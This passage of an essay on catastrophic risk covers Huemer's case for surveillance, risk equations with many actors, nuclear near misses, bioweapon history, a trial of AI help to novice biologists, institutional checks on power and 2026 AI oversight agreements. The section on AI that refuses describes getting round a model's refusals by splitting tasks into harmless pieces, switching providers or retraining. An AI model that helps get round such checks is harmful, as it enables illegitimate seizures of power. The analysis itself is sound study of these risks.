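The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point in *The Case for Tyranny*. He had thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism until he considered where technology might lead. New technologies let people achieve bigger effects at lower cost, and almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. A jet can carry passengers across an ocean or bring down a skyscraper. If this trend continues for long enough, he argues, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. Somebody among 8 billion people will want to, so he expects humanity to last only about a day once that becomes possible.

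The argument requires only that people be diverse, not that they be bad on the whole. Laws, upbringing and evolution make murder and suicide rare, but not rare enough if everyone has the means to kill everyone else. The "tyranny" in his title means monitoring everyone closely, including government officials. He doesn't defend concentration camps or censorship, and he asks his readers for a better idea.

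Several things would have to be true for his conclusion to hold. Destructive power would have to keep getting easier to get until individuals could have it. This hasn't happened with nuclear weapons, which no terrorist group is known to have had in more than eighty years. Someone who wanted to destroy the world would also need the skill to do it, and would have to finish before anyone stopped them. Finally, monitoring everyone would have to reduce the total danger, but governments have committed by far the largest deliberate killings, and a government that can watch everybody is harder to resist.

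### Many people with a small chance each

Suppose *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 people at 1 in 100,000 each, it is about 1%. With a million people at 1 in a million each, it rises to 63%, because there are a thousand times as many people and each person's chance is only ten times lower.

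In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos used this equation to estimate how long a civilisation would survive. He counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, as a rough guide to how many people might someday be able to engineer a deadly disease. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives each of these people a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. The table compares that case with others.

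| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly chance for each | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 69 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 1 million | 16% | 3.8 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% | 8 months |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.8% | 87 years |

The last row shows Huemer's world, in which everyone has the means to destroy the world. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of using them each year, that world would probably not last a century.

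Making people kinder helps little when so many could cause a catastrophe. If everyone in the third row became half as likely to cause one, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 63% to 39%, but the chance of getting through ten years without one would still be under 1%.

These results depend on assumptions that are easy to doubt. For example, if the 180,000 authors had posed that much danger every year since 2015, the world would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching 2026 without such a plague. Probably far fewer of them could make one, or they were much less likely to try than assumed.

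The equation also assumes that people act independently. Suppose instead that the million people belong to 1,000 groups, and that everyone in a group acts together or not at all. Each person still has a one-in-a-million chance of acting, but the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 63% to 0.1%, because there are only 1,000 separate decisions. Imitation could raise the chance over time, if one attack gave other people the idea.

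Sotos claims that his short survival times are the best case for any given average chance per person. That is true if people differ from one another and we know the average, but not if we are unsure of the average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a million people each pose a 2-in-a-million danger a year, and a 50% chance that none of them poses any. The average is still 1 in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 43%, compared with 63% if we knew the average was 1 in a million. There is also a 50% chance that a catastrophe never happens. Since nobody knows the true figure, the equation is better for showing how the danger grows with the number of people than for predicting a date.

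### How close has nuclear war come?

Sotos counts only two people able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. The number has sometimes been less clear. Bostrom cites evidence that American commanders well below the president had authority to launch for part of the Cold War, and that the plotters in the Moscow coup of August 1991 at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

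One of several alarming incidents happened on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer on board, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm him down. Other veterans of the mission have doubted that the captain came so close to using it.

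On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

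Scholars disagree about how dangerous such incidents were. John F. Kennedy put the odds of the missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Lundgren that the superpowers had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. That is a risk of at least 1.5% a year if spread evenly over 45 years. Kenneth Waltz and the political scientist John Mueller thought the risk had always been very low.

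A list of near misses can't settle this, because in each one something went wrong and something else stopped it from getting worse. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radar. The danger each time depended on how many safeguards were left, and the records are least clear about that. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't settle it either. Those 81 years give a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the annual risk, which is consistent with both Lundgren's estimate and a much lower one.

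The many-actors equation also describes nuclear war poorly, because the two sides don't act independently. Each is most likely to attack when it believes the other is about to.

### Biological weapons so far

States have run the largest biological weapons programmes. Japanese forces spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, killing thousands of people, if not more. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

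No state is known to have started a pandemic on purpose. A contagious weapon could easily spread back to the attacker's own population, which gives a government a strong reason not to use one but wouldn't deter people who want everyone to die.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had plenty of money and several trained scientists. It tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, but is not known to have killed anyone with either. In 1995 it released sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. In Oregon in 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

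In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself before he could be tried. A scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax had come from.

These cases suggest that few people have had both the desire to kill on a huge scale and the skill to do it with a disease. The danger depends on how many people have both. But if the FBI was right about Ivins, working in biodefence doesn't guarantee good intentions.

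Destructive technology can also cause harm by accident. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had vanished about twenty years earlier reappeared and spread around the world. It had changed so little that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Sotos considers it a precedent for a preserved organism starting a pandemic.

### Can AI give novices the skill?

If lack of skill has kept people safe, an AI that supplies that skill could remove an important limit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI does this for novices, using 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with no protocols and no training except in safety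 and the use of AI. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

The main test was whether people completed the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That shows no sign of a benefit, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed one. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% to 55%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not originally planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

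Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and people who used AI thought it was less useful by the end than near the beginning.

The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists. AI has improved a lot since then, so the trial is much weaker evidence about current models. It also didn't test whether AI helps trained biologists, who start with most of the necessary skill. However, making a weapon would be much harder than completing these tasks. The participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they didn't have to design a dangerous disease or hide what they were doing.

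### Mass death is not extinction

Bostrom counts an event as devastating civilisation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, more than any past disaster has killed, but almost 7 billion people would survive. He treats extinction, or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, as a separate and stronger version of the hypothesis.

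The Black Death killed a larger share of Europeans than that, and European societies recovered. Even a full nuclear war might leave billions alive. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly from hunger after soot blocked sunlight and harvests failed. Critics dispute how much soot such a war would produce.

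In a model by Joshua Cooper, which Sotos describes, mass death comes long before extinction. The model starts with 10 billion people, each with a 1-in-10-million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half of everyone alive. These figures imply that the population would fall by more than 99% in the first year. Yet extinction takes 8,000 years on average, because the attacks also kill potential attackers, which makes later attacks much rarer. Sotos's own model assumes that the first attack always ends civilisation, which is why its survival times are much shorter.

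A global collapse could be irreversible even if some people survived, because there would be no outsiders to help them rebuild. Bostrom adds that survivors might remember how to make the weapon or rediscover it. In his hypothetical world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, each recovery would bring back batteries and glass, and with them the means to cause another collapse. Survivors might learn to guard against another disaster, but a lasting recovery would require them to succeed every time.

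### Does defence keep up with attack?

Vladimir Slepnev, in his debate with Seth Herd, argued that the power needed to threaten the whole world keeps rising, because everyone else's technology improves too. If someone uses AI to make a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can help find a cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and larger weapons are easier to detect.

Herd replied that defenders would then have to stay ahead in every field of attack, including fields nobody has thought of yet. Suppose there are ten fields, and defenders have a 90% chance of staying ahead in each. If the outcomes are independent, their chance of staying ahead in all ten is about 35%.

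That isn't decisive, because losing one field wouldn't always mean irreversible destruction. Many attacks would be terrible without being final. Imperfect defence could also help a lot. In the million-person example, if it stopped 99% of the catastrophes, independently of one another, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 63% to 1%. But the failures might not be independent, because an attacker who finds a way past the defences can use it again or share it.

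Huemer thinks defence generally loses to attack. He recalls that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would build more missiles, which was cheaper. Huemer says the Soviets then gave up the idea, but they did build a system around Moscow, and a 1972 treaty limited both sides' defences. McNamara was probably right that stopping missiles cost more than building them. But attack isn't always cheaper than defence. Vaccination, for example, eradicated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

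Speed may be a bigger problem than cost. Sotos points out that a defence against a new disease has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people before the disease takes hold. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but mass vaccination began only in December, after the disease had killed well over a million people. AI could shorten the design stage further without speeding up clinical trials or factories much. Defences that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air, can be put in place before a new one appears.

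In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calls simple, cheap methods of causing catastrophic harm "recipes for ruin". He notes that whether a method qualifies depends partly on circumstances, because a germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. He also describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make our destruction nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing or global government.

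*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) adds that the order of inventions matters, since a missile shield is more useful if it arrives before the missiles. Nielsen knows of no recipe for ruin today but expects people to discover one eventually, and thinks some might defeat any defence. He admits this is partly an intuition, which physicists and chemists tend to share more than economists do. If a recipe that defeats any defence exists, the only protection is to stop people from finding or using it, and Bostrom's case for surveillance becomes much stronger. If none exists, that surveillance would create a danger of dictatorship for little benefit.

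Herd concludes that if powerful AI can invent such weapons, it is safer for fewer people to control it. But reducing the number of people helps only if each of those who remain is not much more dangerous. A single ruler with a 1% chance each year of making a fatal mistake is as great a threat as 1,000 people with a 1 in 100,000 chance each, and nobody could overrule him.

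## Can limits that people build replace the ones that nobody designed?

A stable order between dictatorship and destruction would need limits strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, and some way to restrain the people enforcing them. Schmachtenberger's third attractor would have to be something like this. People have built lasting limits before, but rivals, trade or other existing checks usually helped sustain them.

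### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and roughly matched. A weak state can't protect people from feuds or oppressive customs, and a state that society can't control becomes despotic. The corridor is the space between these, where each side has to keep growing stronger to keep up with the other. For example, when a government learns to collect more tax, citizens organise to demand a say in how it spends the money. If they get one, they may trust the government to do more.

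In Acemoglu and Robinson's formal model of this contest, each side has the most reason to invest in its own strength when the two are almost equally strong. A side that has fallen far behind gains little from trying harder, so it gives up. Two countries that start almost alike can therefore end up very different if one starts just inside the corridor and the other just outside it.

Countries can also leave the corridor, as Germany did when the Weimar Republic gave way to Hitler. Germany had an unusually well-organised society at the time. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath et al., 2017) found that people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs and associations. The link was weaker in Prussia, which had a more stable government, so the finding partly supports the idea that society and the state both need to be strong. But it also shows that a strong society can help a dictator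 gain power.

Another criticism is that a society's strength is hard to measure separately from the liberty it is supposed to explain. If we call a society strong because its people stayed free, the theory can't be proven wrong.

The corridor may also depend on the state needing its people's taxes and labour, a need that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce.

### States that restrain each other

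Acemoglu and Robinson mostly consider one country at a time, whereas Deudney's negarchy is an arrangement among many. In his main example, the early American Union, the federal government had a peacetime army of only a few thousand men for decades, while the states' militias were far larger on paper. The constitution also barred the states from keeping peacetime troops without the consent of Congress. This made it hard for the federal government to conquer the states and for the states to attack each other. An ocean helped, because a country next to France or Prussia could hardly have managed with such a small army.

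Deudney thinks nuclear weapons make mutual restraint necessary on a much larger scale, and he sees arms control as the way to achieve it. States would limit and inspect each other's weapons instead of handing their own to a world government.

Argentina and Brazil, which had both secretly worked on enriching uranium, have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since 1991. The inspectors have a strong reason to look carefully because missing something would put their own country in danger. Neither country has built a bomb, but this was an easy case because the two had no serious quarrel and had both recently returned to civilian rule. International inspectors also check the agency's work.

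### England after 1688

William of Orange landed in England with a Dutch army in November 1688. Many of King James II's officers deserted to William, and James fled to France. Parliament then gave William and his wife Mary the throne, and barred the crown from raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without its consent.

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that these limits made the government's promises believable. Earlier kings had forced their subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late. After 1688, a king who broke his word risked losing his funding. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest it paid on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

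Later research makes the change look less sudden. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved mostly with wars. Gregory Clark (1996) found no sudden improvement in the security of private property, which seems to have been secure long before 1688. David Stasavage (2003) found that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs were in power, because many of its creditors belonged to that party. If he is right, the constitution protected lenders mainly when they had enough votes in Parliament.

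Parliament enforced the limit by controlling the money and by renewing the army's legal authority for only about a year at a time. The limit also relied on the rivalry with France, since William accepted these terms partly because he needed money to fight the French. But it outlasted that rivalry. Britain faced no comparable threat for decades after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, yet its monarchs kept losing power. By then, many voters, lenders and politicians had their own reasons to defend Parliament.

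### Germ weapons and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had almost no means of enforcement. It provided no inspectors, and a country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons. The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union's secret programme.

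Rival countries helped expose this. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Soviet institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued. Under a single world government, Pasechnik would have had no other country to flee to. Negotiators later spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

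The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked much better. It limited chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and countries have since phased out about 99% of them. Members agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that didn't join, so those countries would lose markets. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined.

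Cheating was also easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

The Montreal Protocol depended on countries needing to trade with each other rather than on anyone's army. Its problem was also easier to solve because a few large companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were affordable, and no country could gain power over the others by destroying the ozone layer. Germ weapons are easier to hide and can give a government a military advantage. Advanced AI is more like germ weapons in both respects, although the large data centres used to train it are harder to hide than a laboratory.

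### Buterin's substitutes for distance

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin asks how to keep governments, companies and mass movements useful without letting any of them dominate. He starts with economies of scale. If an organisation with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress, the gap widens every year.

Buterin thinks two things used to slow the concentration of power. Distance, internal conflict and the difficulty of coordinating many people held large organisations back, and ideas spread as workers changed jobs and competitors took products apart to copy them. Automation now lets a few people run an enormous organisation, and companies can sell software worldwide without letting anyone else see how it works or change it.

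His remedy is to spread technology on purpose. Governments could ban contracts that keep workers from joining competitors, and could tax companies more heavily the more tightly they guard their technology. He also wants rival systems to work together, whether or not the larger one agrees. For example, a small company could offer its own app for reading posts on a giant social network, so that users could leave the network's app without losing their friends.

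These measures could do a lot to restrain companies, but most need a government to impose them. They do less to restrain that government, unless other countries or its own voters can make it share power. Spreading technology also spreads the power to do harm, which brings back the danger from many actors.

Buterin tries to address that danger with a defence-first technology policy he calls d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up inventions that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and software that programmers can prove is free of certain flaws. Good defensive technology would help people stay free, as he said terrain that favoured defence did in Switzerland and in the Southeast Asian hills that James Scott wrote about.

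Defence-first policy would share some of the drawbacks of limits that nobody designed. Encryption protects a terrorist's messages as well as a dissident's, and a dictator can use better air filters too. Some technology is also hard to classify as defensive or offensive. An AI that finds flaws in software, for example, helps either attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first. The policy could still make everyone safer if it reduces the number of dangers that only an authority with sweeping powers could stop.

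### AI that refuses

Another proposal is to have AI refuse orders, as soldiers can. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. The constitution says Claude should never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Such seizures have always needed "many hands", Anthropic writes, and it asks Claude to think of itself as some of those hands and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

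If AI could be built to refuse illegal orders, a would-be dictator who replaced his officials with AI could still face refusals. But copies of one AI are much less independent of each other than people are. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a separate 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, about 50 will refuse on average, and it is practically certain that some will. If 1,000 copies of an AI all make the same judgement, with a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 95% chance that none of them refuses. This uniformity would be an advantage if the AI almost always refused, because the dictator couldn't find a more willing copy.

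He could instead hide his purpose by splitting the plan into harmless-looking tasks, use another company's AI, or retrain the one he has. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse as a conscientious objector but should not sabotage its overseers or resist retraining, so that people can correct its mistakes. Claude's refusal therefore lasts only as long as the people in charge of training allow it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but not necessarily those the company builds for specialised uses.

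Refusal is therefore most useful alongside outsiders who can check how companies train their models.

### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools, but can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or details of how the models are designed. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

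OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gives four organisations more limited access. Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce will stay for six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what OpenAI promised in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

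Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank. An evaluator such as METR can publish a warning but can't stop a company from releasing a model, so someone else, perhaps a court, has to act on what it finds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

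President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to test its controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

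At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the month, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to tell whether the companies are keeping their word. The value of the audits is less clear, since each company picks its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable, though she has a financial interest in the answer because her firm sells such assessments.

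The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

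Such a promise is hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't. The two countries are also still competing. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. As of early December, they had a way to talk and warn each other, which could prevent a war by misunderstanding, but neither had given the other much power to restrain it.

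### Could the two countries trust each other?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that both governments should want a stronger agreement because a race to build superintelligence is dangerous even for the winner. If superintelligence would let one country defeat all others, rivals have reason to attack before that country finishes building it. The country could also lose control of the system, and even if it didn't, whoever ran the project would gain enormous power at home.

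They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Suppose, with invented scores, that each gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could raise that likelihood. But if racing alone were worth 5 points, each would do better by racing whatever the other did, so trust would not help.

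Which game they are in depends on what their leaders believe. A president who is confident his engineers can control a superintelligence, and who doesn't mind the power it would give him, may value victory at 5. Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That looks optimistic because the most advanced models are commercial products that run on the same kinds of chips as everything else.

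### Who restrains the enforcer?

An authority that can stop anyone from causing a catastrophe might use the same power to rule. This objection applies to Bostrom's surveillance and to any agency strong enough to shut down a superpower's AI project.

One answer is to divide power among several enforcers. Suppose an enforcer has a 10% chance of abusing its authority and a 10% chance of failing to act in a real emergency. If three independent enforcers must all agree before acting, the chance of abuse falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one blocks a necessary action rises to 27%. If any two of the three are enough, both chances are about 2.8%. So dividing power can reduce both dangers, provided the enforcers don't all come from the same group, as Venice's three governing bodies did.

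Another approach is to give the enforcer a power that is of little use for anything else. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin suggested building large-scale AI chips so that they need weekly approval from three international bodies. If those bodies saw a grave danger, they could withhold approval and cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. The three bodies could still threaten to stop everything unless they got their way, but that is a much weaker weapon than an army because using it would also hurt them and their supporters.

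Enforcers may also need less force than the objection assumes. The Montreal Protocol has no police, and Argentina and Brazil rely on each other's inspectors to check their nuclear sites. Such agreements work best when members have something to lose by leaving. North Korea had little to lose when it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb three years later.

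Emergency powers can also expire. For about three centuries, the Roman republic appointed dictators to deal with crises, and they gave up the office within six months. The time limit worked as long as soldiers would not help a dictator break it. The office became dangerous only later, when generals had armies more loyal to them than to the republic. Sulla marched on Rome and became dictator without a time limit in 82 BCE, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BCE.

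All these replies are weakest if ordinary people become able to destroy civilisation from home. Inspecting data centres or restricting trade would not stop them, and an enforcer would have to monitor what almost everybody was doing. Several bodies could share control of the recordings, but anyone who could view them in secret could use them to find members of the other bodies to blackmail.
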